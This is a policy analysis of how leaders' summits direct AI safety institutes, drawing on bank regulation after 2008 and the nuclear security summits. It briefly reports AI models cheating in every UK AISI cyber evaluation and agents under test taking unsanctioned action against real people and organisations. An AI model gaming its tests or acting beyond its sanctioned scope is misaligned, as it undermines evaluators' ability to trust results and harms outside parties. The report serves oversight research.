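# How summits of heads of government steer technical AI governance, and what this does to expert safety institutions

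## How leaders' forums direct technical bodies

At summits, presidents and prime ministers agree on positions, promises and programmes of work that their ministries then carry out. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has become a regular topic at these meetings. Over the same few years, governments have built technical bodies that test AI systems and estimate how dangerous they are. Leaders can give these bodies a task, fund them and listen to their findings. They can also settle a technical question themselves, or give it to someone else, without involving the experts hired to answer it.

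A leaders' forum is a meeting or standing group of heads of state or government, such as the Group of Seven (G7), the Group of Twenty (G20) or a summit between two presidents. An expert safety institution is a public body whose technical staff test AI systems, develop evaluation methods or assess evidence on risk. The best-known kind is the AI safety institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Some governments have renamed theirs, but the older name is still used for all of them.

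### How a summit works

The G7's members are France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada, and the European Union also takes part. It has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2025). Each calendar year, one member holds the presidency, hosts the summit, organises the meetings of ministers and officials, supplies the resources and decides which outsiders to invite. France, the host in 2026, planned seven ministerial tracks, including one on digital matters, and almost 60 working groups.

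The G20 does the same thing on a larger scale, with nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union as members. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and national leaders have met since 2008. The South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), which covers the group's first full cycle of presidencies, counts 21 working groups.

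Officials called sherpas negotiate a summit's text on their leaders' behalf before the leaders meet. In France, the president's diplomatic adviser does this job. Officials in working groups draft proposals, ministers take them up at their own meetings, and the sherpas work the surviving proposals into the summit text. In 2026, for example, the G20's innovation ministers met in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September, ahead of the leaders' summit, according to the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto. A safety institute that wants a sentence in the final document will usually have to persuade its own ministry months before any leader reads it.

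The communiqué is an agreed text that usually has no legal force. Members normally decide by consensus, so any one of them can hold up a sentence, and sometimes they cannot agree on a full text. The G7 issued separate statements instead of a final joint communiqué in 2025 and 2026, according to *What Does the G7 Do?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research organisation.

The G20's weak point is following up on its commitments. In the South African review's survey, 35 per cent of members thought the G20 had not been effective at carrying out its earlier commitments. Some members still opposed closer monitoring, arguing that governments reach consensus precisely because the commitments are not binding. The G20 relies on a troika of the past, present and next hosts to carry work from one year to the next, but fewer than half of the members thought the troika had been effective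 at following up past commitments. The troika also depends on the three hosts being willing to work together. The United States, the 2026 host, withdrew the invitation of South Africa, the 2025 host, and CFR believed this put in doubt the troika's usefulness for continuity.

### What a safety institute does and what it needs

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a technical body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By its own account, it tests leading models before and after release, informs British and allied governments about new capabilities, and researches remedies. It reports having more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion.

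Money for computing matters because cheap tests can be falsely reassuring. An AI agent often gets further with more time and computing power, so a tester who stops it early will underestimate it. The institute warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported.

Access to unreleased models is at the discretion of the companies that build them. UK AISI has won enough trust to test some models before release. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI, no other independent body had achieved this level of access. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the companies can withdraw it at any time.

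Secure facilities matter when testing AI agents. The AI Security Institute disclosed in its own incident report that, during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents under test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute has since changed its security arrangements and says that work remains.

The last issue is freedom to publish. UK AISI publishes evaluations that name the models tested, including models from the largest American companies. Its publication record does not show whether it could do so against a minister's wishes.

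*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluators as independent when they can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institution must last. The paper separates design authority (deciding what to test and how) from infrastructure authority (controlling the computing, data, funding and model access). In practice, an evaluator can have one without the other. In a 2025 joint exercise of the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a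 model. They also examined twelve African evaluation projects, and those with design authority but no infrastructure authority were at most partly independent.

### One finding and the people it must reach

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Suppose an institute tests a frontier model three weeks before its release and finds that the model can break into a hospital group's network, spread through it and shut it down without human help.

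The case is hypothetical but fairly close to reality. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step cyberattack simulations.

The testers first have to check that the result is real. UK AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an apparent success may come from a flaw in the test. They repeat the test, perhaps with a larger computing budget. Then they tell the developer, the only party that can hold back the release the same day. The developer may fix the problem or delay the release, in which case no politician needs to be involved. It may also dispute the finding, or reply that a competitor's model can do the same.

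If the developer goes ahead, the institute's director turns to a minister. In Britain this is the science and technology minister, who has no authority over hospitals or the intelligence agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre can warn hospitals and software makers, and the health ministry can press hospitals to act, but only the prime minister can tell all of them to treat the matter as urgent.

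If the developer is in another country, the finding may also have to reach that country's government, because the institute's own government may have no legal authority over the company. Testing bodies can help by sharing the finding with each other. UK AISI and CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already work together at the technical level, and jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of the model Kimi K3 in 2026. But CAISI would then have to persuade its own superiors, and the finding would have to pass up through the US government as well.

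A leaders' forum is the last to act on a serious safety finding, if it acts at all. The G7 holds its summit once a year. The Japanese Foreign Ministry notes that the presidency may call an emergency meeting, but three weeks is very little time to negotiate anything. Leaders can decide beforehand who must receive such a finding and what that person must then do. *Signals in the Noise* says that safety institutes cannot compel the access or action that the most serious cases would require. Somebody with more authority therefore has to do so.

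### Four ways for leaders to coordinate

Leaders who want a say in technical work have roughly four ways of getting it, and real cases often mix them.

Leaders' forums can give a standing technical body a mandate, which is a formal instruction stating what the body is to do, for whom and by when. The usual example is the G20's use of the Financial Stability Board after the crash of 2008. Another is the G20's work on corporate tax avoidance with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body. A good mandate names who receives the body's findings. Working this way is probably slower, because a body that answers to many governments tends to wait for all of them.

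Leaders' forums can convene and let the host set the agenda. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 worked this way, and each one's main focus largely followed the host country's priorities, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). A host that can shape the event has a reason to put its prestige behind it, and that prestige helps negotiators secure commitments. However, topics shift from year to year and unfinished work lapses. Velasco and colleagues proposed that three successive hosts agree on a common roadmap, which would make this work less dependent on the next host's priorities.

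Leaders can also bargain with each other directly. According to CFR, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping used the 2016 G20 summit in Hangzhou to announce jointly that their countries were joining the Paris Agreement on climate. In the case of the hospital finding, direct bargaining may bring in the one government with legal authority over the developer. But each leader decides how much their experts take part, and the arrangement may not outlast the leaders' relationship.

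Finally, a leader's own office can take over the coordination, with an adviser or a specially appointed official calling the ministries and companies together. A finding then has to reach only that office. Britain has a partial version of this, in that Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of UK AISI, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. This route is short, but it depends on one person holding both jobs. An office without its own testers also has no good way to tell a sound finding from a weak one. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that many overlapping bodies protect AI governance against failure at any single point. They were arguing against a central world body for AI, but the argument seems to apply at least as strongly to a single office.

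### Delegation, orchestration and the agenda

In all of these arrangements except direct bargaining, leaders work largely through somebody else, which political scientists call indirect governance. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two forms. In delegation, a principal gives a task to an agent and keeps hard, "contractual" control. The principal sets the terms and can change them or dismiss the agent. In orchestration, a governor enlists an intermediary that takes part voluntarily because both want the same thing. Abbott and colleagues describe this control as soft.

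When a government delegates to its own safety institute, it appoints the director, sets the budget and can rewrite the remit. A leaders' forum can seldom do any of this because its communiqué binds nobody, so it relies mostly on orchestration, or soft control through an intermediary. In 2019 the G20 leaders welcomed AI principles that drew on existing OECD principles. Three quarters of the members in the South African G20 Presidency's survey later named the G20 principles a milestone, which suggests that soft control can work when the intermediary is willing and the text is ready.

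A national institute that takes part in international work can therefore be under both kinds of control at once. If a summit asks it to do one thing and its ministry pays it to do another, it will normally follow the ministry. Support expressed in a communiqué is of little use to an institute until a national budget funds it.

Delegation and orchestration both concern questions that somebody has already posed. Agenda-setting power is exercised earlier, in deciding which questions a body takes up, how they are framed, and which are left out. In a classic 1962 argument, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz held that a person or group has power to the extent that it raises barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts, even if unconsciously. This idea is taught as the "second face" of power. Baumgartner, in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, credits them with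 drawing attention to keeping issues off the agenda as a fundamental strategy of political control. Leaders at a summit can sideline safety testing in this way. A statement that emphasizes helping small firms adopt AI, as the G7 leaders' AI statement did in 2025, can omit testing without anyone having argued against it.

Nondecisions are hard to prove. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept had not become a useful tool of analysis and that it failed to distinguish covert control from the general bias of a political system. The objection seems right as a warning, because every communiqué leaves out far more than it includes, and most omissions are not significant. An omission is evidence of agenda-setting power only where some record shows that the question had been raised: an earlier text that contained it, a draft, or an unmet request from a government or institute.

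### Political control and expert independence

One argument for letting leaders steer technical bodies is that findings otherwise have to move up through the ministries. Only a leader can tell the health, security and technology ministries to act on the same finding in the same week, and a leader can find money that a junior department cannot. Another argument is legitimacy. Testers can estimate how likely an attack is, but they have no standing to decide what likelihood a country should accept or how much commercial loss it should bear to lower the risk. Voters can at least remove a prime minister who makes those decisions badly.

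All three advantages have limits. A leader answers to voters at home, but an attack using a frontier model may harm people who cannot vote for that leader. Funding follows political attention, which changes. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, UK AISI's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security. A leader with the authority to carry a warning across government can also stop it, and a prime minister who has just announced a large AI investment at a summit has something to lose from the hospital finding. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that evaluators need independence both from the companies selling AI and from a government that has staked political capital on its benefits.

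Independent experts can judge technical questions that summit negotiators cannot settle by agreement, such as whether an agent cheated in a test or would have succeeded with a larger computing budget. They also provide continuity, because staff who tested the last several models can tell when a new one has jumped ahead, whereas a rotating host may never have seen the earlier results. Their credibility is perhaps their most important advantage across borders, because a foreign government has more reason to trust a result that neither the developer nor a minister could edit.

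The competence of experts at safety institutes depends partly on the companies they judge. They must work closely with leading developers to get access, which *Signals in the Noise* treats as a lasting problem because it risks industry capture and weakens the appetite for tougher enforcement. The institutes' continuity also depends on their budgets. Experts also make mistakes, and the 2026 incident at UK AISI, in which agents under test acted against real people, is a fair argument for giving someone outside an institute authority over how it runs dangerous experiments.

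*The governor's dilemma*, by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, describes a general trade-off between agents' competence and a principal's control over them. Competent agents are hard to control because their contributions give them leverage over the principal, so a principal who insists on competence risks agents who go their own way. Control makes agents less competent by restricting how they develop and use their abilities, and insisting on it risks a policy that fails.

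The dilemma looks less severe if leaders choose the broad question, the deadline and the budget, and leave the test methods and the wording of the findings to the technical staff. Leaders would give up little that they need. An institute loses its credibility when ministers can control the wording of its findings, even if they never do.

### Five questions for each case

Leaders strengthen an expert institution when they give it a clearer mandate, more resources, better access to models, more freedom to publish or a more reliable way to inform decisions. They bypass it when they decide a technical question, or assign it elsewhere, without involving the body set up to answer it. A single summit can do both. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) suggest asking of any outside body that checks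 AI whom it serves, what access it requires, who funds it and how it deals with governing structures. Five questions are enough to assess a body that leaders direct.

1. Who writes the experts' question? "Can this model shut down a hospital network?" and "How can hospitals adopt AI faster?" would send the same staff off to quite different work.

2. Who pays and staffs them? The amount matters less than whether somebody can take it away. Adan and colleagues count resources as an evaluator's own only if the provider cannot withdraw them at its discretion during the funded period, and the same test is useful for a public budget.

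3. Do they get access to the models? Access before release is worth much more than access afterwards, when the hospital network is already exposed. It also makes a difference whether the institute has a right to the model or only the company's permission.

4. Can they publish without political approval? Some delay is defensible. If the institute published the hospital finding before the hospitals had repaired their systems, it would help attackers. A short delay for repairs, with a fixed end, is a different thing from a minister's power to suppress an embarrassing result.

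5. Must anyone with power respond? An institute may have staff, access and a free hand to publish, and still see its warning sit unread in a ministry. For the hospital finding, a duty to respond would mean that a named official had to order a delay, or refuse in writing and give reasons, before the release date.

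## Two precedents: bank regulation after 2008 and the nuclear security summits

Heads of government had steered technical bodies in other fields before they took up AI. After the 2008 crash, G20 leaders directed an overhaul of bank regulation through the supervisors and central bankers who already worked on it. Between 2010 and 2016, a larger group of leaders held four summits on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. People who want a new international AI body often cite the banking case, but the nuclear case may be more useful for understanding what happens when leaders stop meeting.

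### How a forum became a board

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, on the advice of Hans Tietmeyer, president of Germany's central bank. According to the Financial Stability Board's *History of the FSB*, the forum brought together national treasuries, central banks and supervisors with the international committees that write financial standards. Helleiner (2010), in *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board?*, describes a busy first year and then a decline. In 2000 the forum listed offshore financial centres by the quality of their regulation and willingness to cooperate, but by 2005 it had dropped the list. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assessed countries against 12 financial standards, but governments could decline to take part or block publication. By September 2008, 126 countries had begun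 or finished an assessment, but the United States and China had not started one.

The forum's revival began before heads of government were involved. In October 2007 the G7's finance officials asked it to plan a reform of financial regulation, and it delivered a detailed plan in April 2008. When the G20's leaders first met that November, the details of their reform programme followed the forum's plan very closely, according to Helleiner. So experts set much of the agenda for a summit that appeared to be directing them. The leaders' own contribution was to tell the forum, in which China, India and Brazil had no seat, to expand its membership urgently.

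At the London summit in April 2009, the G20 leaders re-established the Financial Stability Forum as the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with the rest of the G20, Spain and the European Commission as new members. The board's new tasks, listed in its founding announcement (Financial Stability Board, 2009), were to advise on what market developments meant for regulation, review whether the standard-setting committees were working on the right problems, plan for crises at large cross-border firms, and run early-warning exercises with the IMF. Members promised to implement international standards and undergo regular peer reviews. The standard-setting committees would report to the board "without prejudice to their existing reporting arrangements or their independence". The board's members were central bank governors or their deputies, heads of supervisory agencies and deputy finance ministers,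 with no presidents or prime ministers among them.

Leaders then began assigning tasks to experts, who reported back to them. The Financial Stability Board's *Improving Financial Regulation* (2009), its report to the Pittsburgh summit that September, listed what members had finished and what was coming: new capital rules by the end of 2009, the actual percentages in 2010, and a phase-in once the economy had recovered. The board also told the leaders bluntly that parts of the private financial sector had begun to expect business as usual, and that it needed their support for the hard decisions ahead.

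In their Pittsburgh statement, the G20 leaders endorsed the board's charter and announced "strict and precise timetables" for reforms that included higher capital standards (G20, 2009). They told the board to report to finance ministers before the next summit and to start peer reviews of uncooperative jurisdictions by February 2010.

American self-interest did much to make this possible. Helleiner points out that US officials faced enormous pressure to tighten the rules at home, but feared that American finance would lose business to countries with looser ones. If all countries tightened their rules together, that risk would mostly disappear. European governments had a similar motive. Developing countries, hit by a crisis that had started elsewhere, wanted better regulation of American and European markets.

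### The Basel III capital ratios

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold and how prepared they must be for sudden demands for cash. According to the committee's own history, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries founded it at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted currency markets. The committee agreed on its first minimum capital ratio in 1988, twenty years before the G20's leaders first met.

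A capital ratio divides a bank's capital by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. The most dependable capital is common equity, the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first. Under the old minimum of 2 per cent, a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets needed $2 billion of common equity. Basel III raised the minimum to 4.5 per cent and added a "conservation buffer" of 2.5 per cent, so the same bank now needs $7 billion.

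Suppose the bank loses $2 billion. Under the old minimum it could have had no equity left. Under Basel III it still has $5 billion, which is above the 4.5 per cent minimum. But it has used up most of its buffer, and it faces limits on dividends and bonuses until it rebuilds it. The real increase was larger than these figures show, because the new rules also made banks apply stricter deductions before counting their equity.

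A working group of the Basel Committee did the calculations and published them in *Calibrating regulatory minimum capital requirements and capital buffers* (2010). For the minimum capital requirement, supervisors in seven countries calculated each bank's net income as a share of its risk-weighted assets in each period. They used the worst results to estimate the loss that a bank would exceed only about once in a hundred periods. They reasoned that creditors will deal only with a bank they expect to survive a loss of that size. For large banks, the loss averaged 3 per cent of risk-weighted assets across the seven countries, with a median of 4 per cent. It was 8.66 per cent in the worst country, while in the best, banks still made a small profit.

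For the buffer, the group looked at losses in past crises. Among banks that lost money in the recent crisis, cumulative losses across 14 countries averaged 5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, with a median of 3 per cent. The highest national figure was above 25 per cent.

Arithmetic alone could not produce 4.5 and 2.5 per cent from ranges that wide. The working group acknowledged that there was no single correct approach and wrote that its paper should inform the final judgement without prejudging it. It also described errors in both directions. Government rescues had probably made past losses look smaller, and failed banks were partly missing from the samples, but better rules might make future losses smaller than past ones. Other groups supplied a cost-benefit study and a bank-by-bank estimate of the reforms' effects.

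The Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, which oversees the committee, made the final choice under its chair, Jean-Claude Trichet, president of the European Central Bank. The group agreed much of the design in July 2010 and the percentages on 12 September, according to the Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital standards* (2010). It also decided that the minimum would rise to 3.5 per cent in 2013 and 4.5 per cent in 2015, and that the buffer would follow in equal yearly steps from 2016 to 2019. Large banks needed a lot of new capital, and the governors wanted them to raise it without cutting lending during the recovery.

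The package went to the leaders in Seoul two months later. In the G20's *Seoul Summit Document* (2010), they endorsed the "landmark agreement" and committed to putting it into national law, starting on 1 January 2013 and finishing by 1 January 2019, the dates the governors had chosen. The paragraph endorsing the deal contains no percentages.

Neither the leaders nor the committee could enforce the ratios on a bank, so member countries had to write them into their own laws and regulations, and national supervisors applied them. From 2012 the committee monitored their progress, publishing reports twice a year and regularly updating the G20's leaders. Between 2012 and 2016 it reviewed every member's risk-based capital rules, and many members brought theirs closer to the agreed standard during the reviews.

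### What the leaders added and what critics said

The leaders' clearest contribution was a deadline. The G20 Research Group records that they had committed to support an agreement by the time of the Seoul summit. In *Global Financial Regulatory Reforms* (2010), South Korea's Financial Services Commission credits them with speeding up the original timetable. The previous accord, Basel II, took almost six years to prepare, while the governors agreed the Basel III ratios two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed. A crisis on that scale would have hurried the work even without the leaders, but a fixed summit date gave the committee's 27 jurisdictions a reason to stop haggling.

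They also gave supervisors political cover, because a supervisor facing complaints from domestic banks could point to a public commitment by the country's president or prime minister. The leaders left the numbers, the definitions and the supervision of individual banks to the experts.

Central bankers and supervisors decided how severe a crisis banks should be able to survive and how much lending a country should give up for that safety, and the leaders approved their decisions. A fair objection to this division of labour is that both questions are partly political.

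The answer may also have been wrong. *Setting Bank Capital Requirements* (2020), an article on the economics blog Money and Banking, criticises the committee's 2010 cost-benefit study for overstating the cost of capital. The study assumed that banks would cover the whole cost by raising lending rates, that investors would not accept lower returns from safer banks, and that no other policy, such as central bank interest rates, would adjust. Even so, the article concludes that a careful reading of the study supports a ratio of at least 16 per cent, more than double the 7 per cent agreed. However, 7 per cent was a minimum, and countries could go higher, add up to another 2.5 per cent during a credit boom, and demand more from the largest banks. The gap between 7 and 16 per cent is still large, and the summit provided no independent check on it.

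Helleiner's criticisms of the FSB mostly concern its membership and what it can make members do. Most countries had no seat, yet the board wanted all of them to meet certain standards. One reply is that membership had become much wider. By June 2009 the Basel Committee, like the FSB, had invited every G20 country to join. The board also began by pressing non-members only on broad principles of cooperation and information exchange. These steps made the complaint less urgent, but countries outside the board still had no vote. Helleiner suggested letting groups of countries share a representative, as they do at the IMF, or making the board answer to a body with more universal membership.

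Accountability was weak for members as well. The board's charter created no legal rights or obligations. Because the plenary worked by consensus, a country that ignored the standards could in effect be expelled only if it agreed. The staff was tiny. The charter allowed consultation with the private sector but made no similar provision for wider social groups, when many people blamed the crisis partly on the industry's influence over its regulators. The economist Barry Eichengreen proposed independent panels that could find a country in breach and let others restrict its banks. Another economist, Dani Rodrik, thought such ambitions were a mistake and preferred strong national rules supplemented by limited international cooperation. Governments built something closer to what Rodrik preferred, although they continued to agree on detailed common standards.

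Helleiner also warned that the board's fate depended on the leaders' forum that created it, whose own future was hard to predict. As a precaution, the leaders called for a more permanent organisation at Cannes in 2011 and endorsed a revised charter in June 2012. In January 2013 the FSB became an association under Swiss law. It still exists, but much of the urgency has faded. The Basel Committee finished the last parts of Basel III in 2017, but its governors later postponed the start date to 2023, and the European Union began applying most of them only in 2025.

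The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 established in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, puts more pressure on countries to comply. At Pittsburgh the leaders called on it to publish a list of high-risk jurisdictions by February 2010, and it did so that month. Non-compliance meant blacklisting in the financial markets, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Banks elsewhere run extra checks on business with a listed country or refuse that business, so the list can hurt a government that never agreed to the standards.

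### The nuclear security summits

Nuclear security means protecting nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the main international technical body in this field, publishes guidance and sends advisory missions to countries that request them. Its inspectors check that governments do not divert civilian material to weapons, but they have no authority over a site's guards and fences, which each country regards as a domestic matter.

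In Prague in April 2009, Barack Obama called for an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years and announced a summit on the subject. Leaders and representatives of 47 countries met in Washington in April 2010. Summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

The leaders wrote few common rules and relied mainly on pledges that each brought on behalf of his or her own country, which diplomats called "house gifts". Later, groups of countries also made joint pledges, or "gift baskets". These pledges avoided the usual problem with consensus, because no country could veto what another promised to do at home. Each pledge also had a natural deadline, since the leader would meet the same colleagues two years later. In 2010 Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in both research reactors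 and bombs. The last of it left for Russia in March 2012, days before the Seoul summit.

More than a dozen countries gave up all their highly enriched uranium between Obama's speech and the final summit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium) in 2012 and 24 in 2016. The White House reported that participants had carried out nearly three quarters of the roughly 260 national commitments they made at the first three summits. The count of countries is much better evidence, because governments chose their own pledges and could promise things they already planned to do. The summits were not solely responsible for the uranium removals, since the United States had been running a removal programme for years, but they probably made it faster.

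The pledges made at the nuclear security summits dealt almost entirely with weapons-usable material in civilian programmes, which was only about a sixth of the world's total. Most of the remainder was in military hands.

The summits gave the IAEA more prominence but little secure funding. The leaders repeatedly endorsed its central role in nuclear security, and several governments announced donations at the summits. However, most of the agency's more than 150 member states did not attend, and some of them resented a small group setting the agenda for everyone. The agency's regular budget provided only a few million euros a year for nuclear security. Most of its money for this work came from the Nuclear Security Fund, which it had set up in 2002. The fund relied on voluntary contributions, often tied to particular projects, so the agency would do badly on Adan and colleagues' test of whether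 a provider can take resources away.

Russia, one of the two countries with by far the largest nuclear stockpiles, did not attend the final summit. The leaders who did attend handed over the work through five action plans, one each for the IAEA, the United Nations, Interpol and two voluntary partnerships, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and the Global Partnership against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Participants could not instruct the IAEA, which answers to its own members. They could only promise to argue for the listed measures inside the agency and to help pay for them.

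Some of this work continued after the summits ended. About 40 countries formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group, where senior officials kept meeting, and the IAEA held ministerial conferences on nuclear security in 2016, 2020 and 2024. A 2005 amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material came into force in May 2016, after summit participants had pressed for ratifications. Countries also continued to give up their highly enriched uranium, including Ghana in 2017 and Nigeria in 2018, both with the IAEA's help.

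Progress then stalled. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's count fell to 22 countries in 2018 and was still 22 in 2023, when the organisation reported that security conditions were getting worse in many places. The Global Initiative suspended its meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The most durable results were physical or legal. A country that has shipped its uranium abroad, for example, does not need another summit to keep it away. The loss of the leaders' deadline mattered most for guarding the material that remains. That work takes money and attention every year, and testing AI models resembles it much more than it resembles removing material.

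### Copying the financial model for AI

In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled partly on the FSB, in the Foreign Affairs essay *The AI Power Paradox*. They also proposed a scientific panel similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and a way for the major AI powers to avoid an arms race. National regulators and standards bodies would support the stability board, which would pool their expertise to prevent AI crises or stop them spreading across borders. The board would also work directly with the large technology companies, much as financial authorities pay special attention to banks whose failure could bring down others.

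Brookings, a US research organisation, made a similar argument in its July 2026 column. AI company chiefs had just proposed a US-led standards body at the G7 summit in Évian. Brookings urged the leaders to accept the proposal, provided that governments and civil society took part and the resulting standards were enforceable. It offered FATF and the Basel Committee as models. However, the column wrongly states that the G7's leaders created the Basel Committee after the 2008 crisis. The committee had already existed for 34 years, and the leaders gave it a deadline and their backing. The mistake affects the argument because, if leaders had created such a committee in response to a crisis, they could presumably do the same for AI.

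Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from nuclear institutions instead. The proposal begins with national regulation of frontier models. An International AI Agency, growing out of the safety institutes' network, would then align the national rules and monitor compliance. A separate agreement would stop countries from importing the most advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. This would give the agency leverage similar to that of FATF's list, because a country that refused to take part would lose access to chips it needed.

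Belfield thinks chips are a good point of control because many steps in their supply chain involve only one to three companies. The plan depends on frontier models continuing to need huge concentrations of computing power. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training over many sites. The plan also built on reporting requirements that the US government revoked in January 2025.

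The biggest difficulty with copying the FSB is that most AI safety institutes lack the kind of legal powers over developers that bank supervisors have over banks. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which can demand information from providers of general-purpose models and seek fines. Long before 2008, bank supervisors could license banks, inspect their books, set their capital requirements and in serious cases close them, and international standards told them how to use those powers. An FSB-style peer review would examine whether each country applied the agreed standard to its own firms, but most countries would have no regulator to review, and many would have no frontier developer either.

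Defenders of the analogy can reply that the Basel Committee itself has no legal authority over banks, and that leaders can encourage governments to give national bodies more power. At Seoul, leaders agreed that supervisors should have unambiguous mandates, enough independence, adequate resources and the tools to intervene early. A similar commitment on AI would be useful. However, the leaders at Seoul were asking for improvements to existing supervisors, whereas many governments would first have to pass a law giving somebody the right to examine an AI model before release.

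AI risk is also harder to measure than bank risk. The Basel working group had a ratio that everyone recognised and long records of banks' losses, yet its results ranged from a small profit to a loss of more than 8 per cent. The ratio was also less reliable than it seemed, because the committee later found worrying variation in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. AI testers have no agreed unit of danger and few disasters from which to estimate one. They could more easily agree on procedures, such as how long to run a test and who must see the result, than on a single safe threshold.

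The timetable would also have to be much shorter. More than eight years passed between the governors' agreement on the ratios and the date they were due to apply in full. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time.

The incentives that helped in 2009 might partly carry over, since AI companies also dislike following different rules in each country. But the United States promoted common bank standards because it already meant to tighten its own. A government that does not plan to restrict its AI developers has much less reason to persuade other governments to restrict theirs.

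## The AI summits and the network of safety institutes

In 2008 the G20's leaders could turn to bank supervisors who had worked together for decades, but in early 2023 no government had a comparable team for testing frontier AI models. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, funded one and organised a summit while the team was still hiring. By the end of 2024 nine countries and the European Union had formed an international network of safety institutes. Summit hosts then moved on to other subjects. The institutes kept working, though the British and American ones and the network have all dropped "safety" from their names.

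### A taskforce with a line to the prime minister

The idea of a British AI summit predates Sunak's interest in it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces it to a House of Lords committee that suggested holding a summit on ethical AI in London by the end of 2019. Nothing came of the suggestion for years. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 strengthened doubts about whether a light-touch approach by existing regulators would be enough.

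In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, with £100 million of initial funding. In June Sunak announced the summit, and the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an advisory board that included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

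A new unit in a junior department would normally spend months arguing for staff, computing power and the attention of the intelligence agencies. The prime minister's backing probably saved the taskforce much of that time. It also helped secure at least a public promise of access to companies' models. Sunak said in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not allowed testing before release.

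Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute a week before the Bletchley Park summit and launched it there on 2 November 2023. The taskforce became the institute, which therefore started with staff and a budget. Under its founding document, the institute would test advanced models, do basic research on safety and share information, but it was not a regulator. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money.

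Britain therefore gained a testing body that had money and prestige but no legal right to see a model. Ritchie and colleagues note that the government, unlike the European Union, held back from regulating the development of frontier AI. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to fill this gap but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. It kept the institute, which the previous prime minister had created.

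The summit also influenced when the American institute was announced. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later, as the Bletchley summit opened, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute in a speech in London. The Commerce Department put it inside NIST, the standards agency. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, much less than Britain's institute received. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before and after release, and that autumn it worked with UK AISI to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

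### What leaders agreed in Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the next summit in May 2024. At a virtual session, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration and attached a Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science. They promised to encourage their institutes to work together and to make their methods compatible where possible. The statement created no secretariat and committed no money.

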